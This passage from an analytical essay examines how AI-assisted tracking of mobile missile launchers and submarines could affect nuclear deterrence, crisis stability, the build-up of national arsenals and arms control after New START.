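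| Share of decoys recognised | Real launchers dismissed, out of 100 | Chance of dismissing none |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 87% |
| 80% | 1.5 | 21% |
| 90% | 4.3 | 1% |
| 99% | 25 | practically zero |

In a conventional war, an attacker might spare four launchers to avoid wasting weapons on 810 decoys, but in a disarming strike those four could destroy several cities. A careful attacker would therefore set the program to recognise only about half of the decoys, and would need about 1,100 warheads. Even then, it would have a 13 per cent chance of failing to target at least one real launcher.

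Using several sensors improves these odds but does not remove the trade-off. If each of three sensors independently recognises half of the decoys, together they recognise 87.5 per cent, which leaves 2.1 apparent targets per real launcher. But if each sensor also wrongly dismisses 1 per cent of the real launchers, about 3 per cent of those launchers escape.

The same figures give a rough test of whether a decoy is worth its cost. The attacker aims two warheads at each decoy it cannot recognise. If it recognises 90 per cent of them, it uses an average of a fifth of a warhead per decoy, so a decoy is good value only if it costs less than delivering that fifth. A simple imitation of a lorry probably does, but one that drives, gives off heat and travels with escorts may not.

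An attacker that learns to recognise one decoy may be able to recognise all others of the same design, as with submarines of one class, and the defender might not find out. Using several designs reduces this risk. Without someone on the ground, the attacker likewise cannot check whether the objects it has dismissed really are decoys.

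## Whether deterrence survives partial or suspected vulnerability

An attacker that cannot be sure its software works has a reason to hold back, but the defender cannot inspect that software and may fear that it does work. A fourth view is that such fears are dangerous long before any country can carry out a disarming strike. A government that doubts its weapons would survive may build more of them, prepare to fire them sooner or loosen its control over them, even if its doubts are mistaken.

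### The case that doubt is enough

Geist and Lohn (2018) make this argument most fully in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* The paper draws on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017 on how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040.

The 16 people at the first workshop imagined future rivalries, including one in which New START collapsed and Russia gained a large lead in nuclear arms. They seemed to agree that advanced AI would make a standoff less stable, but also suggested that every destabilising technology has a stabilising counter. The 19 people at the second workshop disagreed about whether AI could find and target retaliatory forces. One group, mostly nuclear-security experts, concluded that it could. Another, which included a prominent expert on AI-generated fakes, replied that most machine-learning programs can be manipulated, so states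 could keep their launchers hidden. The 15 people at the third workshop discussed how to protect a force from such a search, and suggested attacking the sensors and communications rather than the AI.

Geist and Lohn conclude that AI could do harm whichever group is right, because a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". They add that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works. Its owner might trust it too much in a crisis, and a rival unsure how well it works might rush into precautions. Workshop participants agreed that the riskiest period comes just after a new AI capability appears, before anyone has learned its limits.

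In an earlier RAND model of the hunt for mobile launchers, even an attacker that knew where a launcher was would need three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones to cover everywhere it could drive during a ten-minute missile flight. One or two nuclear cruise missiles would be enough if fired from close by. A serious attempt to destroy the launchers would therefore require weapons near the rival's borders, where they would cause alarm, and the opportunity to use them would last only minutes.

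The workshops are good evidence of what some experts believed in 2017, but they could not test how governments react to suspected vulnerability. Geist and Lohn also say that people who expected AI to change little were probably underrepresented. Soviet behavior late in the Cold War is better evidence of how governments react. Soviet leaders feared an American first strike that never came. They considered a system that would have fired surviving missiles automatically, then reportedly chose one called Perimetr, which would pass launch authority to officers in the field.

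Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains how beliefs about a technology can differ from its performance. People trust it too much at first, then too little after accidents and disappointments, even as it improves. Their expectations match what it can do only after they gain experience. He thinks the first stage is the most dangerous, because a government that overrates its surveillance might take chances in a crisis. Horowitz presents this as a conceptual model and notes that some technologies do not follow it. The model describes how users learn about their own systems, but a rival sees only budgets, exercises and boasts, and could go on overrating a system after its owner had discovered its faults.

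Bracken considers the hunt for mobile missiles an arms race for a similar reason. Governments want to destroy missiles, but they also want to avoid falling behind in military AI, so they may keep investing even if the hunt goes badly. Rivals will find this race hard to measure. Satellites could count missiles during the Cold War, but they can't photograph the programs inside a data centre.

### How much retaliation is enough

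Whether partial vulnerability matters depends on how much retaliation a government needs to threaten. In the 1960s McNamara's Pentagon defined "assured destruction" as the ability to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry after absorbing an attack. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Pentagon analysts estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill 15 per cent of the population and destroy 59 per cent of industry. Doubling the number would raise those shares to 21 and 72 per cent. The standard therefore required almost 200 such warheads to reach their targets, and beyond that each extra warhead added less damage.

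These thresholds were matters of judgement. An early government paper in the National Security Archive states that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would deter an attack, but assumes that killing about 55 million people would be enough. McNamara's speech on the same policy, *Mutual Deterrence*, used a round figure of 400 delivered weapons.

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought such figures had little to do with how leaders make decisions. *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence* (Boyd, 2016) quotes his view that a decision bringing "even one hydrogen bomb on one city" would be a catastrophic blunder. Bundy later called his position existential deterrence. It holds that an attacker can never be sure of destroying every weapon, and that the chance of a few arriving is enough to deter an attack.

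The table applies both standards to two real submarines and to the hypothetical force of 50 mobile launchers used earlier to explain exchange models. It assumes a yield of 100 kilotons for every warhead. The area a warhead destroys is proportional to its yield to the power of two-thirds, so each counts as about a fifth of a one-megaton warhead. The submarine rows assume that the boat survives and all its warheads arrive.

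| Surviving force | Warheads that arrive, on average | Share of McNamara's 200 | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 launchers, all in garrison | 0.9 | 0.1% | 60% |
| 50 launchers, 20 in the field | 4.3 | 0.5% | 99% |
| 50 launchers, all in the field | 9.4 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| One British submarine | 40 | 4% | certain |
| One American submarine | 90 | 10% | certain |

All of these forces are far too small to meet McNamara's standard, but all except the first clearly meet Bundy's. Even the first would leave an attacker with a 60 per cent chance of losing a city.

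Several governments have in practice accepted something close to Bundy's standard. Britain and France built forces large enough to get through Moscow's missile defences, not to match Russia's arsenal, and by Wu's account China long relied on an enemy's uncertainty. Boyd argues that the United States would be just as easy to deter. Its leaders have described a single terrorist bomb as an intolerable catastrophe, and it has installed some 1,400 radiation detectors at its ports. He adds that a country with no missiles left after an attack might still retaliate later with a smuggled bomb.

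*What Deters?* (Barnett 2001) raises five objections to existential deterrence, some aimed mainly at a plan to store warheads far from their missiles. The strongest is that Americans may be projecting their own fears onto others. Germany and Japan fought on through devastating bombing, and in 1918 the Soviet government signed a treaty that cost it 34 per cent of its population and 54 per cent of its industry. These comparisons are weaker than they look, because the Soviet losses were mostly people and factories in surrendered territory. All three governments were also already at war, and none had started a war knowing that it would lose several cities within an hour.

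Barnett is more persuasive about allies. A country's threat to retaliate may protect its own cities without convincing anyone that it would risk those cities for another country. Geist and Lohn quote the British defence minister Denis Healey, who said that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians but that the Europeans needed a 95 per cent chance to feel reassured. Partial vulnerability might therefore damage American alliances even if the United States itself remained safe from attack.

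Albert Wohlstetter made a different objection in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a RAND paper from the late 1950s. A commentator had written that ten hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand. Wohlstetter answered that this seems obvious only if one assumes that all ten would reach their targets. Existential deterrence lowers the number of weapons that must survive an attack, but some still must, and a country with a small arsenal may fall short.

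### When striking first looks safer

Bundy had in mind a leader choosing between attack and peace. In a severe crisis, a leader may instead believe that war is coming and that the only choice is who strikes first.

Suppose country B has 50 warheads, each able to destroy one city in country A. If B strikes first, A loses 50 cities. If A strikes first, it loses one city for each of B's warheads that survives. A's leaders think B will attack with probability p if they wait, so A would lose an average of 50p cities by waiting. If a tenth of B's warheads would survive, A would lose five cities by striking first, which looks better than waiting once p exceeds 10 per cent. If nine-tenths would survive, p would have to exceed 90 per cent.

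This calculation gives the fiftieth city lost the same weight as the first. A leader who agreed with Bundy would think losing one city nearly as bad as losing fifty, and would mainly want to know whether any warhead would arrive. The table shows how sure each kind of leader would have to be that B was about to attack before striking first looked better than waiting. It assumes that B's warheads survive independently of one another.

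| Share of B's warheads that survive | If each city counts equally | If losing one city is as bad as losing 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 50% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 99.5% |
| 2% | 2% | 64% |

For a leader who thinks like Bundy, a gradual loss of survivability hardly matters until almost nothing is left, provided that each part of B's force survives or is lost independently of the rest. If one detection method would expose either all of the force or none of it, a 10 per cent chance of survival lowers the threshold to 10 per cent in both columns. An AI breakthrough that worked against a whole class of submarines is therefore a much greater threat to existential deterrence than a steady improvement in sensors.

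B's leaders may be frightened too, but striking first helps them only if A's weapons are vulnerable. If 90 per cent of A's force would survive, B would gain little by attacking, however exposed its own force was, and would do better to hide its weapons or prepare to launch them on warning. The incentive to strike first is strongest when both forces are exposed, because each government then knows that the other has a reason to strike first and raises its own estimate of p.

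Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, predicts in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France will all lose the ability to hide their second-strike forces at about the same time, 20 to 25 years after she wrote. She calls this "transparency parity" and says one might argue that equal vulnerability would be stabilising, since any new missile would be exposed as soon as it was deployed. That might discourage a build-up. In a crisis, however, equal vulnerability would give every side a reason to act quickly, and she also expects that all these forces would have to stand on high alert.

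### Which countries are most exposed

Exposure is unlikely to be as equal as she expects, because countries hide different weapons in different places from different opponents.

| Country | Main hidden weapons | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 submarines | Vast patrol areas; silos and bombers too | No mobile missiles |
| Russia | 198 long-range launchers, 13 submarines | Two kinds of hidden force; large territory; defended bastions | Submarines easier to detect than American ones |
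| China | About 130 long-range launchers, 6 submarines | Large territory; many new silos | Stores most warheads apart from missiles; noisier submarines |
| France | 4 submarines | Access to the open Atlantic; aircraft too | Few submarines |
| Britain | 4 submarines | Access to the open Atlantic | One boat on patrol and no other nuclear force |
| India | 88 launchers, 3 submarines | Two kinds of hidden force | Submarines rarely on patrol |
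| Pakistan | 126 launchers | Main rival is India, not a superpower | No missile submarines |
| North Korea | Launchers, number uncertain | Mountains and tunnels | Small territory; the United States is hunting for its missiles |

The United States is the least exposed and North Korea probably the most. Britain is harder to rank because its submarine at sea may be as difficult to find as an American one, but if an enemy found it, Britain would have nothing else to retaliate with. Horowitz notes that British and Chinese missile submarines have to pass through known choke points, though he thinks monitoring them there would take a very large number of sensors and better batteries.

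Gottemoeller makes a better case on mobile missiles than on submarines. She expects commercial satellites and AI to expose Russian and Chinese launchers in the foreseeable future. She says she used to doubt that the seas could become transparent, but she now includes submarines because she thinks rivals will keep pace with one another in quantum sensing. Coy's calculations suggest that background magnetic noise would keep the range of such sensors short even if rivals did keep pace.

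Geist and Lohn point out that the United States wants to track a minor power's launchers, but Russia and China fear the same technology could eventually threaten their own. Bracken thinks Pakistan and North Korea have been slow to see the danger to their forces. Such forces may be vulnerable even to conventional missiles, drones and stealth aircraft, which a president could threaten to use much more credibly than nuclear weapons.

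### What a worried government can do

Bracken expects most countries to respond by building more missiles. If a tenth of the missiles would survive an attack, expanding the force from 50 to 100 would raise the number of survivors from five to ten. But new missiles of the same type add little protection against a detection method that exposes every missile of that type. They also make the rival more fearful, especially if they are accurate enough to use in a first strike.

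Another response is to rely on missiles in silos, which are not hidden, and launch them on warning. Geist and Lohn describe Russia moving this way. Around 2000, Moscow planned to scrap its large silo-based missiles and rely on mobile ones. It later began building the Sarmat, a new large silo-based missile, apparently because it had come to worry about the mobile force. A silo would probably not survive an attack, so Russia would have to fire the Sarmat before the incoming warheads landed, or rely on a defensive system called Mozyr to make them explode short of the silo.

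The risk is a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the system was wrong. Suppose a system produces one convincing false alarm every ten years and officers catch 99 per cent of them. The chance of a mistaken launch over 30 years is then about 3 per cent. AI could lower that chance by recognising real launches faster, which would give leaders more time to think. But Horowitz points out that engineers would have to train it on simulated attacks, and that officers who trusted it too much would be less likely to reject a false alarm as Petrov did.

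Sending launchers into the field makes a force much more likely to survive, but Bracken warns that a full dispersal would shock every government watching and might provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Leaders may also move a few missiles just to show resolve, and rivals could mistake the bluff for preparation for war. Routine peacetime patrols would avoid much of this danger, because a rival that often sees launchers leave their bases has less reason to panic when they leave in a crisis. But patrols cost money, and a country that keeps its warheads in storage would have to send the launchers out unarmed or give up some central control.

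The last response is to let commanders, or machines, fire if the leadership is dead or out of contact, at the risk of unauthorised or accidental use. Horowitz argues that countries confident in their second-strike forces have little reason to take such risks, while vulnerable ones such as North Korea, or even Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate. Autocratic leaders have a further motive, because a machine will not disobey an order to fire. He admits that there is almost no evidence yet on how states will use AI in nuclear command.

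### What explains China's build-up

China's nuclear buildup looks like the clearest case of a country responding to such fears, but the evidence is indirect. Bracken wrote in 2020 that a forecast doubling of China's arsenal "may reflect" an understanding in Beijing of how effective AI-directed searches had become. He inferred this from the timing and cites no Chinese document or official. Geist and Lohn say that China and Russia both appear to believe the United States wants to use AI against their nuclear forces, but the debate they describe in detail took place in the Russian military press.

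There is better evidence that China fears counterforce attack in general. Cunningham and Fravel warned in 2015, before most of China's build-up, that American advances could prompt one. China's choice of silos is also consistent with this fear. A state that had lost faith in hiding its launchers might want hundreds of fixed targets to use up an attacker's warheads, and a warning system so that it could fire its missiles before they were hit. But a state worried only about accurate missiles and American missile defences might do the same without considering AI.

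China could also have other motives for building more silos. Gottemoeller reports that many experts wondered in 2021 whether China was trying to match the United States and Russia, and she thought China was moving away from a purely retaliatory posture. A larger arsenal would give China more freedom to act over Taiwan, and China has to consider India and Russia as well as the United States. Fear of a counterforce strike is probably one cause of the build-up, but there is little public evidence that fear of AI tracking contributed.

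### Limits on tracking, and the talks after New START

Gottemoeller wants military measures such as decoys and defences, and she also proposes three kinds of agreement. Nuclear states could declare second-strike forces a sanctuary that nobody may target. They could exchange information about these forces and set up secure lines between leaders. They could also limit some of the technologies and weapons that threaten second-strike forces, though she concedes that the history of controlling technology "is not encouraging".

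For submarines, a sanctuary could mean a promise not to trail them or a promise to keep attack submarines out of agreed waters. A promise not to trail would be very hard to verify, because passive sonar gives no sign that it is in use and a country might never know its submarine was being followed. If it did find out, complaining could reveal where the submarine had been and how well its sensors worked. A rule about areas would be easier to police, because a country already watches its own bastion for intruders. But the United States would have little reason to accept such a rule, since its missile submarines do not depend on a bastion and it would give up one of its main advantages over Russia and China.

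A pledge not to target these forces would be weaker still, since a country can change its missiles' targets within minutes. An inspector also cannot tell whether a sonar program is listening for attack submarines or missile submarines. Participants in the RAND workshops thought it might be easier to monitor the satellites and other platforms that carry the sensors than to control the AI. Geist and Lohn suggest an agreement not to base certain weapons within a set distance of mobile launchers. Satellites could check compliance for missiles on land, but not for cruise missiles on a submerged submarine.

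Verification can also conflict with concealment. Arms control treaties traditionally forbid each side from interfering with the satellites the other uses to check compliance. Gottemoeller suggests adapting that rule to cover the many new sensors, and expects better sensing to make treaties easier to monitor. But the satellites that count launchers for a treaty could also help target them in a war, so a country that promised not to jam those satellites would give up one of its defences. Negotiators might get around this by letting each side count the other's launchers at their garrisons and hide its own in the field.

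Horowitz favours more modest steps. One is an agreement to share information about accidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on a Cold War agreement about incidents at sea. Another is a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, which the American and Chinese presidents endorsed in November 2024. He expects the countries least sure of their forces to be the least willing to sign, although their automation would be the most worrying.

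Governments have made little progress on formal limits since New START expired. Six months after the expiry, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's limits for a time, but that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

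Diplomacy picked up in November. In *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Blinova (2026) reports that Vladimir Putin, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the three countries will discuss reducing those risks. These talks could cover crisis communication or notice of exercises without limiting any weapons.

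A three-way treaty will be harder to reach. China is resisting Trump's proposal for one, partly because its arsenal is smaller, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026). Better tracking would strengthen that objection. If a treaty held China to its present 620 warheads but left American satellites, attack submarines and software unrestricted, the number of Chinese weapons likely to survive an attack could fall every year even if both sides complied fully. For the same reason, Bracken expects efforts to cap the arsenals of smaller nuclear powers to fail early as tracking improves.
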